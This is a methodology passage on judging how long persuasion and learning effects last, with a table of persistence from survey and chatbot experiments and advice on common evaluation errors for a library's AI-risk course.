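For *The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects*, Coppock (2017) ran 18 experiments and questioned people again about ten days later. The effects of new information lasted longer than those of framing, which stresses one side of something people already know. He suggests that framing briefly changes how much weight people give a consideration, while information gives them a new one. If so, telling people that criminals can clone a voice should have a longer-lasting effect than describing AI development as a race.

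Other researchers have used different messages and waiting times. Tappin and Hewitt, in *Estimating the persistence of party cue influence in a panel survey experiment*, told Americans where the parties stood on policies. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults discussed political issues with a chatbot that tried to persuade them. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared chatbots with human persuaders, including champion debaters, and later questioned 2,782 of the people whom the chatbots or humans had tried to persuade. Velez and colleagues also ran a smaller test in which a chatbot presented social media positively.

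| Source | Message | Time until the later survey | Share of the effect left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tappin and Hewitt | Party positions | 3 days | About 50% |
| Coppock | Various short texts | About 10 days | About 50% |
| Velez and colleagues | Chatbot on social media | 3 weeks | 60% |
| *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* | Chatbot on political issues | 1 month | 36–42% |
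| Hackenburg and colleagues | Chatbot on policies | 5 to 10 months | 14% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Human persuaders on policies | 5 to 10 months | 5%, which could be chance |

The messages differ too much for the rows to form a single curve, but an effect measured on the day is clearly a poor predictor of the effect over the following year. Some texts have effects that hold up better than most over a few weeks. *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion* (Coppock, Ekins and Kirby, 2018) found that opinion articles moved readers by about half a point on a seven-point scale, and that this shift lasted at least a month.

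If the course's effect on the gap fell from 10 to 5 points by the last survey, the librarians would need 2,000 people instead of 500 to detect it. The gap could also keep growing after the course if the better-informed remember more of it.

### Common errors and how to spot them

If a report gives many figures on reach but no results from questions testing what people learned, its evidence may show only that people watched. According to *Retrospective and learnings from AI in Context*, the 80,000 Hours video about AI escaping human control had 8.9 million views by December 2025, and 97.3 percent of its ratings were positive. On average, people watched 29 percent of it. The charity acknowledges that it lacks good data on who watches and whether watching changes what they do.

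Chen and Abramovitch, in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, tried to improve on view counts. They multiplied viewing time by scores for how valuable the audience is, how well the message gets across and how much the rater agrees with it, then divided by cost. The score for getting the message across comes closest to measuring learning, but it is based on the rater's judgement, not a test of viewers. *Rethinking the impact of AI safety videos*, a reply, argues that viewing time is the wrong measure if the goal is to get people to act.

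Research on political news gives another reason for caution. *Do people learn about politics on social media?* combined 76 studies covering 442,136 people. The observational studies showed no sign that people learned from social media, and the experiments showed only small gains.

Some evaluators count more worry as more knowledge, so their measures can't show that someone learned something and became less worried. The Existential Risk Observatory measured awareness this way. According to *Paper Summary*, it recorded a lower estimate of the chance of extinction as no effect. Someone who had believed extinction was certain and then learned that experts disagree could not have counted as a success. An AI company that treats falling worry as proof of learning makes the opposite error.

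Changing people's minds is generally a poor sign that they have gained accurate knowledge. Hackenburg and colleagues found that persuaders who made more factual claims changed more minds, and that the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims. Whether listeners thought a persuader had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were wrong.

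Surveying only the people who came is another common error, and the Harvard event is an example. A report that doesn't say how many people the organisers invited, or how many left before the end, may have this problem. It can even reverse a result. Suppose 100 less-informed people take the library's course and 50 of them would answer a question correctly. If 30 of the other 50 don't return the survey, 50 of the remaining 70 are correct, or 71 percent. The gap with the better-informed, who score 80 percent, then looks like 9 points instead of 30. The librarians should report how many people in each of the four groups answered each survey.

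People may also give the answer they think the organiser wants. This is likely if their stated opinions change a lot but their answers to factual questions don't, or if the change disappears when someone else asks. It may be less of a problem in anonymous online experiments. In 2019 Jonathan Mummolo and Erik Peterson told participants in several survey experiments what the researchers expected to find, and this hardly changed the results. But residents who hand their forms in person to a librarian they like have more reason to give the answer they think the librarian wants.

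Asking about something the course didn't cover can help. In the study by Coppock, Ekins and Kirby, readers changed their views on the article's subject but hardly at all on others. If people who took the library's course also said they were more worried about asteroids, the librarians should suspect that these people were being agreeable or had become more anxious in general.

A result of no change can also mislead, because the questions may be unable to detect a change. In their study of humanlike wording, Hou and colleagues gave one group alarming articles to check that a single reading session could shift answers to their survey. The librarians could teach a few volunteers the whole course in person before the trial. If the volunteers' scores didn't rise, the questions would probably need rewriting.
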